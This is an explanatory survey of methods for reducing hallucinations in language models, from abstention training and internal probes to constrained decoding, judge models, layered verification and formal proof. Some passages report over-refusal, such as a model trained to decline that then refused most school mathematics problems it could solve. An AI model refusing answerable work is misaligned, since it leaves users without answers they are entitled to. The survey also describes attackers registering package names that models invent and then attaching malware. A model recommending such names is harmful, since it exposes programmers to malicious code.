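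He and colleagues suggest that errors on SimpleQA come mostly from missing facts, which makes confidence less useful for separating questions the model can answer from ones it can't. That is a weak defence, because declining matters most when the model lacks the facts. The training questions may be a better explanation. They came from mathematics and from HotpotQA, which supplies passages to read, so the model had little practice judging its own memory of obscure facts.

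### Signals inside the network

Ferrando and colleagues found the name-recognition signals described earlier with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They defined a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only on the unknown ones across all four types.

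Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about things it didn't know, and removing the feature made it decline far fewer. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player, so a developer who only strengthened the feature would lose correct answers too.

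A probe reads internal signals without changing them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For each token, the probe takes the model's internal vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For training labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every name and date in thousands of long answers. Its labels agreed with a person's in 84 percent of 50 cases, so some of the examples the probes learned from were wrong.

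On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the network, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes much more computation. The stronger probe also worked on subjects that were not in its training data, scoring 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics. Probes trained on one model usually did almost as well on text from another. But probes trained only on short answers did noticeably worse on long ones, which matters because short answers take much less work to label.

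These figures are less reassuring in practice. When the stronger probe wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine items, it caught about 70 percent of invented ones. At those rates, in an answer with 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14, miss about 6 and flag 8 that were correct. It can also miss a false relationship between real things, such as crediting two real scientists with a paper that neither of them wrote.

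The simple probe does not change the network, so it has no side effects, but the additions in the stronger version can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing any drift from the original model during training. With a moderate penalty, the AUROC for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was still 0.89, and the model did as well as before on a broad multiple-choice exam.

Developers can also use probes to supply rewards for training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, did this with Gemma 3 12B. When a probe flags one of the model's claims, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes grade the response, and reinforcement learning uses those grades. Grading with probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using the grader with web search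 that they were trained to imitate. During training, the grading probes read the activity of the original model, which stays fixed, so the model in training can't earn a better grade merely by changing its own internal signals.

The full system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections, and the other 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing its answer, so that the rest of the text didn't build on the mistake. An untrained model with the same monitoring and insertions hallucinated roughly 31 percent less. Much of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use.

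Suppressing the signals that precede a hallucination is a more direct intervention. In *From Noise to Narrative*, a paper from the Quebec AI institute Mila, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found that scrambling the input activates more concepts in a model's middle layers, as though the scrambled input were meaningful. They also had the small model Gemma 2B-IT summarize texts and used Vectara's HHEM detector to score how faithful each summary was. The concepts active while the model processed a text predicted its summary's score.

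Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* reports that suppressing the "culprit" concepts significantly reduced hallucinated content, and describes the method as "ready for deployment". It gives no figures, and the description seems premature because the experiment used one small summarizing model and relied on an automatic detector to identify hallucinations. The experiment also tested only faithfulness to a supplied text, so it doesn't show that suppressing concepts would stop a model from inventing a birthday when answering from memory.

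### Changes between releases

Developers don't usually publish experiments that isolate one change to a commercial model, so outsiders have to compare releases. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini can be compared fairly directly, because Kalai and colleagues gave both the same SimpleQA questions. In their run, GPT-5-mini again declined far more often than the older o4-mini and answered fewer questions correctly. It got 16.0 percent of the questions right and 20.8 percent wrong.

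GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't mean it knew less. When the instructions said that wrong answers would not be penalized, it answered almost everything and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini. The extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so declining those questions was the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

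The changes can look even larger on AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. The rate was reportedly 89.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.5 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra. If each model failed to get 50 of 100 questions right, the older one would have given about 45 wrong answers and the newer one about 17. The question set changed between the two results, in October 2026, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller, but new questions alone probably can't explain a drop of 55 points.

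Artificial Analysis reports a 4 percent rate for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on the current questions. The models belong to the same family, so their low rates could well have a common cause, such as similar rewards in training.

We can't tell from scores what caused such a change, in Google's models or in OpenAI's. It could come from new rewards, better recognition of unfamiliar names, or the model more closely following the test's instruction to answer only when confident.

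Claude Fable 5.2's results suggest that more reasoning is an unlikely explanation. At its three highest reasoning settings, its accuracy was 77, 78 and 79 percent and its net score was 64, 65 and 67, which imply hallucination rates of about 57, 59 and 57 percent. With more reasoning, the model got slightly more answers right, but it guessed about as often when it didn't have the right answer.

### Lost correct answers

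Training a model to decline questions in one subject can make it decline questions it could have answered in another. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, an older one that labels questions the model can't answer with "I don't know" and trains on those labels. The original model solved 83.0 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4 percent and declined 91.3 percent. By a measure that counts only wrong answers, this would have been an improvement, since these fell from 16.3 to 6.4 percent. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6 percent, so this kind of damage is avoidable.

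Over-refusal can also be hard to notice because a model may decline a question on one attempt and answer it correctly on another. *CalibraRL* (2026) looked at questions to which a model sometimes replied "I don't know" and checked its other attempts. On many of the questions, those attempts were mostly wrong, so declining was reasonable. On some, they were right more than half the time, and on a few they were nearly always right.

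*CalibraRL* and *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both respond by setting a separate reward for declining each question. If most of the model's attempts at a question are right, declining it should earn less. *TIAR* beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions without losing accuracy. That is just over half, so the adjustment is at best a modest improvement.

Stopping a model whenever a probe fires has a similar drawback. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Llama 3.3 70B, which normally attempts about 80 percent of the questions and gets fewer than 30 percent of those right. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect a model to be both accurate and helpful.

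The harm from an unnecessary "I don't know" depends on what the system does next. If it has nothing else to consult, the user loses the answer. If it can search, the mistake may add only the time and expense of a lookup. A developer could therefore require high confidence for answers from memory and send all other questions to a search engine, although this works only for facts that some page contains.

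## Restricting what the model can write

Training a model to decline makes false answers less likely, but software that controls which tokens the model may write can make some false answers impossible. This control is especially useful for the names of software packages, which programmers use to download and run code. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name, attach malicious code and wait for people to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined about 200,000 programming answers from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist, and all five models invented 104 of the same names.

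### Blocking tokens step by step

Constrained decoding starts with a rule, such as "the name after an install command must be on this list". At each step, software works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to an output that obeys the rule. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For a token v in A, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) / (the sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A)

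The software then picks a token in the usual way and works out A again for the next step.

Suppose the list contains only three packages, protobuf, google-auth and google-api-core. A user asks how to install Protocol Buffers, Google's data format, for which the right package is protobuf. The model leans towards google-protobuf, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, give as an example of an invented package. With made-up probabilities, the first two steps might look like this:

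| Step | Token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | google | 60% | Yes | 67% |
| First | proto | 30% | Yes | 33% |
| First | pb | 10% | No | 0% |
| Second, after "google" | -proto | 90% | No | 0% |
| Second, after "google" | -auth | 6% | Yes | 67% |
| Second, after "google" | -api | 3% | Yes | 33% |
| Second, after "google" | (end of name) | 1% | No | 0% |

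After "proto", the only allowed continuation is "buf". The model therefore writes protobuf 33 percent of the time, google-auth 44 percent and google-api-core 22 percent. It can no longer invent a package, but it picks the wrong one two times in three. Without the rule, it would have written protobuf about 30 percent of the time, so the rule has mostly replaced invented packages with real ones that are wrong for the task.

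This happens partly because the software applies the rule one token at a time. The token "google" was probable only because google-protobuf was, and the software blocks that name only after "google" has been written. The model's original probabilities for the complete names were 30 percent for protobuf, 3.6 percent for google-auth and 1.8 percent for google-api-core. Rescaling those to total 100 percent would give protobuf 85 percent. Software can get closer to this result with beam search, which keeps several unfinished names and compares their overall probabilities, but this takes more computation.

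### Package names in practice

PackMonitor applies such a rule to the 706,618 names on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. A parser follows the model's output and switches the rule on only after "pip install" in a block of code. Because one token can cover several characters, the software stores the list as a network of character-by-character paths and checks each token against it. Building the network takes 4.4 seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second. Responses took 7 to 28 percent longer with the rule.

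Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. The rule reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3 and 8.4 percent to zero. When the models were asked to check and revise their own answers instead, 2 to 8 percent of the packages were still invented. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning cut one model's rate of invented packages from 16.1 to 2.7 percent, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 72.6 to 45.7 percent.

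The zero follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. The rule also left HumanEval scores unchanged, but HumanEval asks for short functions, which don't need install commands, so it couldn't have detected a worse choice of packages.

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small models with seven softer defences, including retrieval and decoding methods that shift probabilities without forbidding anything. None eliminated invented packages. Retrieval worked best on average, lowering the rate of invented packages from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, but it raised the rate in JavaScript for seven of the eight models. To assess the choice of packages, the researchers also listed the ten packages whose descriptions best matched each task. Only about 15 percent of the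 models' recommendations were on those lists. This measure is strict, since a useful package may have an unusual description, but it shows that far more of the recommended packages exist than clearly suit the task.

A rule on install commands also leaves the rest of the answer unrestricted. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent JavaScript package. Of 17 models, 16 responded as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. PackMonitor's method, adapted to JavaScript, would block the name in the install command but not in the usage example. And once a model has written "pip install", PackMonitor's grammar requires at least one package name, so the model can't stop and say that no suitable package exists.

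### Schemas and the cross-provider study

Many developers restrict the form of an answer rather than its vocabulary. A grammar defines which sequences of symbols are valid, and a schema lists the fields an answer must contain, often in the JSON data format. If software enforces the schema token by token, another program will be able to read the finished output. The contents can still be false, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave birthdays that were correctly formatted but wrong.

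A schema may even encourage invention if it has a required field that the model can't fill truthfully. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) reports evidence of this from a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The models recommended engineering software for a website with an inventory of 82 tools. The researchers tried three restrictions: giving the model database records about relevant tools, giving it the list of 82 names with an order to use no others, and requiring JSON. All three were instructions in the prompt, so the models could break them. The hallucination rate is the share of tool names in the answers that were not in the inventory. The table gives averages, in percent, for one standard model from each company in each of two generations:

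| Restrictions | Older models | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Database records | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| List of names | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| JSON | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| Records and list | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| All three | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The gains held across model families. The study made 6,912 calls to 12 model configurations, including versions that reasoned first, and the full set of restrictions cut the error rate by 79 to 95 percent in every one. Reasoning made little difference. The remaining error rates varied more, with 3.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 13.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding JSON to the other two restrictions halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, from 22.6 to 11.3 percent, but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, from 2.9 to 3.8 percent. A developer who switches models can expect a list of names to keep helping, but should measure the effect of JSON again.

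A model can get few tool names wrong and still make an error in most of its responses. With all three restrictions in place, 92 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses named at least one tool from outside the inventory, partly because the model named 19 tools per response.

JSON alone raised the rate for all six standard models. The researchers suspect that models filled in the tool-name field because it was required, but they didn't test a schema that allows an empty field. Some of the increase, though probably only a few points, may come from the measurement, because their software found tool names more reliably in JSON than in ordinary text. In a check of 50 responses, 27 of the 28 names it missed were in ordinary text. A schema can also list the permitted values for a field. If software had restricted the field to the 82 names token by token, the rate in that field would have been zero,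 as it was with PackMonitor.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), Luo, Zhao and colleagues restrict a model's reasoning to paths, which are chains of these facts. Software identifies the entity in a question, collects every path of up to two steps from it, and stores the paths as text in a tree, where paths that begin the same way share a branch. A small model writes a path while the software blocks any token that would leave the tree. The model then writes a provisional answer without restriction. A second, more capable model reads ten of these paths with their answers and writes the final answer, also without restriction. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a variant that restricts one triple at a time and lets the model write freely between triples.

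The restriction guarantees that every step in a path is a fact in the graph. Luo and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. All the paths they checked, which were those behind correct answers, were in the graph. Without the restriction, only 48.1 percent of such paths on the harder set were in the graph, yet the share of correct answers there hardly changed. The restriction therefore mostly improved the explanations on that set, though it also improved the answers on the easier one. In one case, the unrestricted model correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, Alabama, after writing a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa.

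A valid path can still fail to answer the question. When an untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths under the same restriction, the system found a correct answer to 28 percent of the easier questions. After the researchers trained the model to choose relevant paths, the system did so for 93 percent. The trained system still made such mistakes. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it followed a valid path from her government post to Queensland and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane.

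A valid path may also lead to a correct answer without proving it. To find Niall Ferguson's wife, the system went from Ferguson to his child, then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer was right, but having a child together doesn't prove that two people are married. The system may also answer when the graph lacks the necessary fact. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow" because the actor wasn't in the graph.

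### Copied quotations and numbers

A model that retypes a quotation can change it. A safer design has the model write only a reference, such as "sentence 14 of the contract", and has software copy that sentence from the stored document. This guarantees the exact wording if the software also reserves quotation marks for copied text. Otherwise the model could type an invented quotation next to a real one. In Brunello's Eiffel Tower example, copying would have kept the figure of 330 in metres.

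An exact quotation can still mislead. If the model may quote part of a sentence, it can take "safe for children" out of "not safe for children". Requiring it to copy whole sentences prevents that, but doesn't supply missing context. For example, Lexis+ AI could have quoted the overruled *Casey* decision word for word and still been wrong about current law.

The same approach works for numbers and other data. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) introduces SymGen, in which the model mixes its own text with references to fields in the data it was given, and software fills in the values. In the paper's experiments, this made the text easier to verify without lowering its quality. The values that software fills in can't contain copying errors, but the model may refer to the wrong field or type a number itself.

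*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to check numbers that the model types. Each value comes from the database with an identifier, which the model must attach when it uses the value. Before showing the answer, the display software compares the typed number with the stored one. It marks a match as verified, puts a warning on a mismatch and leaves numbers without an identifier unmarked. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified", because only the display software can add it.

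In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's database gives the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412 percent. The model wrote 5.69, and the software put a warning on it because the rule required an exact match. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted 5.69, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would also have accepted 6. Solatorio proves that a verified number always matches a stored value under the chosen rule. He provides sample code but doesn't report how often models attach identifiers correctly.

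The check ignores the words around the number. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69 percent but attached the identifier for the Philippines, the number would still be verified if the rule allowed the rounding. Displaying the country and year next to the mark would help readers notice the mismatch. The protocol also doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates, such as the ratio of two stored values.

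### Choosing the list

A restriction can only enforce the reference world that the developer gives it. In the cross-provider study, the researchers looked up the 197 most frequent names outside the inventory. About 59 percent of the mentions of these names referred to real products, such as the circuit-design program Altium Designer, and none of the 197 names was a fabricated product. Fabricated names probably vary more, so there may have been some among the rarer ones. Still, many of the "hallucinations" were errors only because the products were not among the 82 tools in the website's inventory. Counting them as errors is reasonable for a site that vouches for the tools it recommends, but a user who wants the best program might prefer the unrestricted answer.

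A list that doesn't fit its use can block correct output. Python developers install Protocol Buffers as protobuf but import it as google.protobuf. Applying PyPI's list to import lines as well as install commands would block that correct import, along with modules such as os and math, which come with Python and aren't on PyPI. Evaluators have made the same mistake. Djire and colleagues found that counting such built-in modules as invented can inflate a hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov reported 127 names invented by all five models, but later found that 26 of them were correct import names.

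A list can also include things it should exclude. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI, and the registry doesn't review first uploads. Churilov found that people registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months, in one case with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. A rule that checks names against the live registry will allow an invented name once an attacker registers it. A frozen list would keep blocking the name, but it would also block new legitimate packages.

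*Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts any package first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff as a hallucination, even a harmless one, because the model can't have learned about it in training. By that definition, a rule based on today's registry doesn't guarantee a hallucination rate of zero. For a company worried mainly about malware, the safest list is probably one of packages its own staff have reviewed. PackMonitor accepts such custom lists, but the model then can't put any other package in an install command, however well it suits the task.

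## Checking answers before they are released

A list of approved packages can't stop a model from picking one that doesn't suit the task. A system can instead let the model finish writing and then check the answer by asking the model again, using a judge model or running ordinary software. Each check misses errors that another might catch, so some designers use several.

### Asking the model again

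SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples several answers to the same question and flags sentences on which they disagree. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it relies on the intuition that a model's answers vary less when it knows the subject. A plain comparison of words would treat "3 July" and "the third of July" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in a 2024 paper, avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. A small language model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

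H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so the entropy of its answers is ln 3, or about 1.10. If eight of ten answers were 3 July and two were 15 June, the entropy would be 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten were the same.

A single score for a whole biography is little help, because some of its claims may be true and others false. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that scores each claim separately. Software draws 25 new answers to the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. A claim that 20 answers support, 2 contradict and 3 leave open scores 0.64. But a claim that all 25 answers contradict scores 0, the same as one that all 25 support, so a developer also has to check which group the answers fall into.

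How well these methods work depends heavily on the test. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, well below the 0.71 that Obeso and colleagues found on long answers. Its best imitation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. Combining 31 signals, including whether the answer changes when someone rephrases the question, raised the AUROC to 0.825. That figure comes from the best run, so it probably overstates the method's performance a little.

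Agreement between samples can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, calls these repeated errors "ghost" hallucinations and finds them harder to detect than "flickering" ones, which change from sample to sample. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that small open models gave with very high probability. More than 68 percent of one class of confident errors survived ten resamples, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. Measuring how the network's final layer spread its remaining probability over other tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but would still miss many errors.

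A different model may not repeat the same mistake. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools samples from several models and computes the entropy over all of them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a second model processes the first one's answer without generating any text. Software then measures the probability the second model assigns to those exact words. If the probability of "3 July" is low, the system can withhold the date or search for it.

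Different models share many errors. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, 55 percent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other inventions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, so a developer can't fix the problem just by buying a better second model to check the first.

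### Judge models as gates

A judge model can compare an answer with a source instead of with other answers. The judge usually works claim by claim, following the procedure HalluHard uses for grading. If it finds a claim unsupported, the system can delete the claim, ask for a correction or withhold the whole answer. This check can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, provided the source gives the correct fact.

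*Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a July 2026 paper from the software company FlowX.AI, tested two small commercial judges on 2,700 responses from the public RAGTruth collection. Older models had written the responses from supplied texts or data, and people had marked unsupported passages in about 35 percent of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843. These are good results for a check that needs no training, but at any threshold that releases most of the good answers, either judge would also release some unsupported ones.

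*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models check work against lists of requirements. The models often accepted partial evidence as full evidence, or added requirements that weren't on the list. When checking an answer before release, such a model might pass a full date of birth when the page gives only the year, or reject a correct date because the page writes it differently.

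*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reviews research in which judges fail most on derivations and on elaborately written wrong answers. In one setting, elaborate writing raised the rate of confident errors from 1.5 to 7.9 percent. Training a model to satisfy a judge may therefore make its answers more persuasive instead of more accurate, so developers should probably use a different judge to check answers before release.

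Kim and colleagues simulated a judge without a source by grading models against another model's answers. The judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. A source gives the judge better evidence, but the judge will still approve an answer that accurately repeats an error in the source.

### Matching values and checking sums

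Ordinary software can check some claims without a language model. FlowX.AI's method for documents such as invoices searches the document for each value the model extracted, first for an exact match and then for an approximate one, and checks whether the value appears near the right label. It also checks whether the line items sum to the subtotal, whether the tax and total agree, and whether the invoice date comes before the due date.

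In the paper's worked example, the model extracts a total of €1,234.56. The software adds 0.30 to the score if that figure appears in the document, 0.40 if it follows a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 if it is a well-formed amount, and 0.15 if it lies in a plausible range. The correct total scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the figure passes only the last two tests and scores 0.30, so the system sends the document to a person.

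Suppose the model instead returns the subtotal as the total. That figure appears in the document but beside the wrong label, so it scores 0.60. It would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7, though the separate check that tax and total agree should catch the error either way. Approximate matching is useful when the document writes 1234.56 without a comma, but it could also accept a wrong total such as 1,243.56, which matches the correct one in six of its eight characters.

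These checks work best on fields with a definite value and place. They can't confirm a paraphrase, and they accept an invoice whose figures are fraudulent but consistent. FlowX.AI also tested a simplified version of the matching on RAGTruth, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.640. At the chosen threshold it caught 84 percent of the hallucinated responses, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 64 percent of the faithful ones. Blocking every flagged response would therefore withhold most of the good answers.

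The paper describes the method as a strong detector for structured data, the kind of task it was meant for. On that part of the test, it caught 95 percent of hallucinated responses, and 65 percent of its flags were correct. But the results by task imply that about 64 percent of all those responses contained a hallucination, so a flagged response was hardly more likely to contain one than a response picked at random. A stricter threshold for flagging might work better, since the AUROC of 0.667 indicates some signal. In RAGTruth, models describe data in prose, so the result doesn't establish how well the method works on invoice fields.

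### HALO

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* is also the clearest statement of the view that a system can enforce "zero hallucination" even if its model can't. The paper compares this with safety engineering, where designers assume that a component will fail and try to contain the failure. Its design, HALO (Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight), has six layers:

| Layer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
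| Grounded generation | Retrieves passages from approved documents and has the model answer from them |
| Constrained execution | Runs the work as a fixed set of steps, with limits on calls to models and tools |
| Multi-signal verification | Scores the answer with a judge model, source matching and checks such as sums |
| Calibrated abstention | Declines, searches again or asks a person when the scores are too low |
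| Total traceability | Records every search, tool call and model output |
| Continuous oversight | Scores every run on nine measures, looks for changes over time and tests repairs |

When hallucinations increase, software in the oversight layer traces them to a step in the workflow and proposes repairs, such as a new instruction or an additional check. Each repaired version must outperform the current one by a statistically significant margin on cases with known answers. If it does, it handles a small share of real requests, perhaps 10 percent, before it replaces the current version.

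The paper illustrates this with a fictional insurer whose system reads claim documents. A repair lowers the hallucination rate from 0.28 to 0.08 and raises correctness from 0.72 to 0.88, still below the example's target of 0.90. FlowX.AI says it made these figures up to explain the mechanism, so they are not evidence that HALO works. The company sells such systems, and the paper reports real measurements only for the judge and the matching, not for the full design it argues for.

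FlowX.AI also tested the simplest way of combining layers, which is to average the judge's score with the matching score. This gave AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.837, slightly below the judges alone. FlowX.AI suggests learning how much weight to give each score, or withholding an answer if either check rejects it. At the threshold used in the test, the second option would withhold at least 64 percent of faithful responses, because matching alone flagged that many.

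Some smaller systems, such as Hintsanen's instruction and gate and Goodfire's probes and corrections, have been tested and reduced hallucination considerably. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested three layers of protection around retrieval, one of which compared answers from different models. When all the retrieved pages contained the same false information, models from three companies nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. The models were given the same pages, so their agreement showed only that the pages were consistent.

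### Whether escape rates multiply

HALO's paper claims that the system's escape rate is the product of the layers' miss rates. This can't apply to all six layers. Traceability doesn't stop any false answers, oversight mostly finds them after release, and abstention acts on scores from the verification layer, so it isn't a separate detector. The claim makes most sense for separate checks on the same answer, such as a judge and a matching program.

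For two checks, the escape rate is

escape rate = m × s

where m is the share of false answers that the first check misses, and s is the share of those that the second check also misses. A check that catches 95 percent of false answers lets 1 in 20 through. If the second check is equally good and its errors are independent, s is also 5 percent and only 1 in 400 escapes. If it catches only half of what the first missed, 1 in 40 escapes.

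Researchers usually report the correlation between two checks' errors, φ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if equally accurate checks always fail together. When both checks miss a share m, the escape rate is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a judge does when it compares a claim with a source. If the same correlation held for two checks that each miss 5 percent, 1 false answer in 48 would escape:

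| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | False answers that escape |
| --- | --- |
| 5% (independent errors) | 1 in 400 |
| 42% (φ = 0.39) | 1 in 48 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 |
| 100% (no help from the second check) | 1 in 20 |

Adding more judges helps little. n judges with average correlation φ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ) independent ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics, so Kohli's nine were equivalent to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, but the rate would have been about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to just 2.7 independent ones.

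A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so choosing judges from different companies helped, though this made much less difference in Kohli's test. Changing the type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such decision model.

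The best evidence on the other side is the study of judges checking lists of requirements, where errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either makes, an equally accurate second judge would repeat roughly 28 to 34 percent of the first one's errors. Two judges that each miss 5 percent would then let through between 1 in 72 and 1 in 58, which is better than Kohli's correlation implies but much worse than the 1 in 400 expected if their errors were independent.

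A judge seems to work better paired with a program that follows fixed rules than with another judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents and found that two judges together missed 5.2 percent of the actions they should have stopped, although multiplying their individual miss rates predicted 1.1 percent. A judge and a set of rules missed 1.3 percent, close to the prediction. This supports HALO's choice to combine a judge with source matching, at least where the matching is accurate enough to be useful.

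*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* still lists as an open question whether such layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance. A developer can still measure the whole system directly by feeding it answers known to be false. The system would have to stop about 1,200 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 in 400 gets through. The developer should also test it with correct answers, because false alarms add up across checks. Two checks that each wrongly stop 5 percent of correct answers could together stop as many as 10 percent.

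### Formal proof

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If a step doesn't follow, a sound kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for routine use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Language models, which can invent references, can now also write proofs too long for anyone to check by reading.

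The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the most important example so far. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had established that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

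Mathematicians could trust the result without reading 17 million lines, because they only had to understand the statement and the definitions behind it. Loeffler and Stoll had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It was also part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement.

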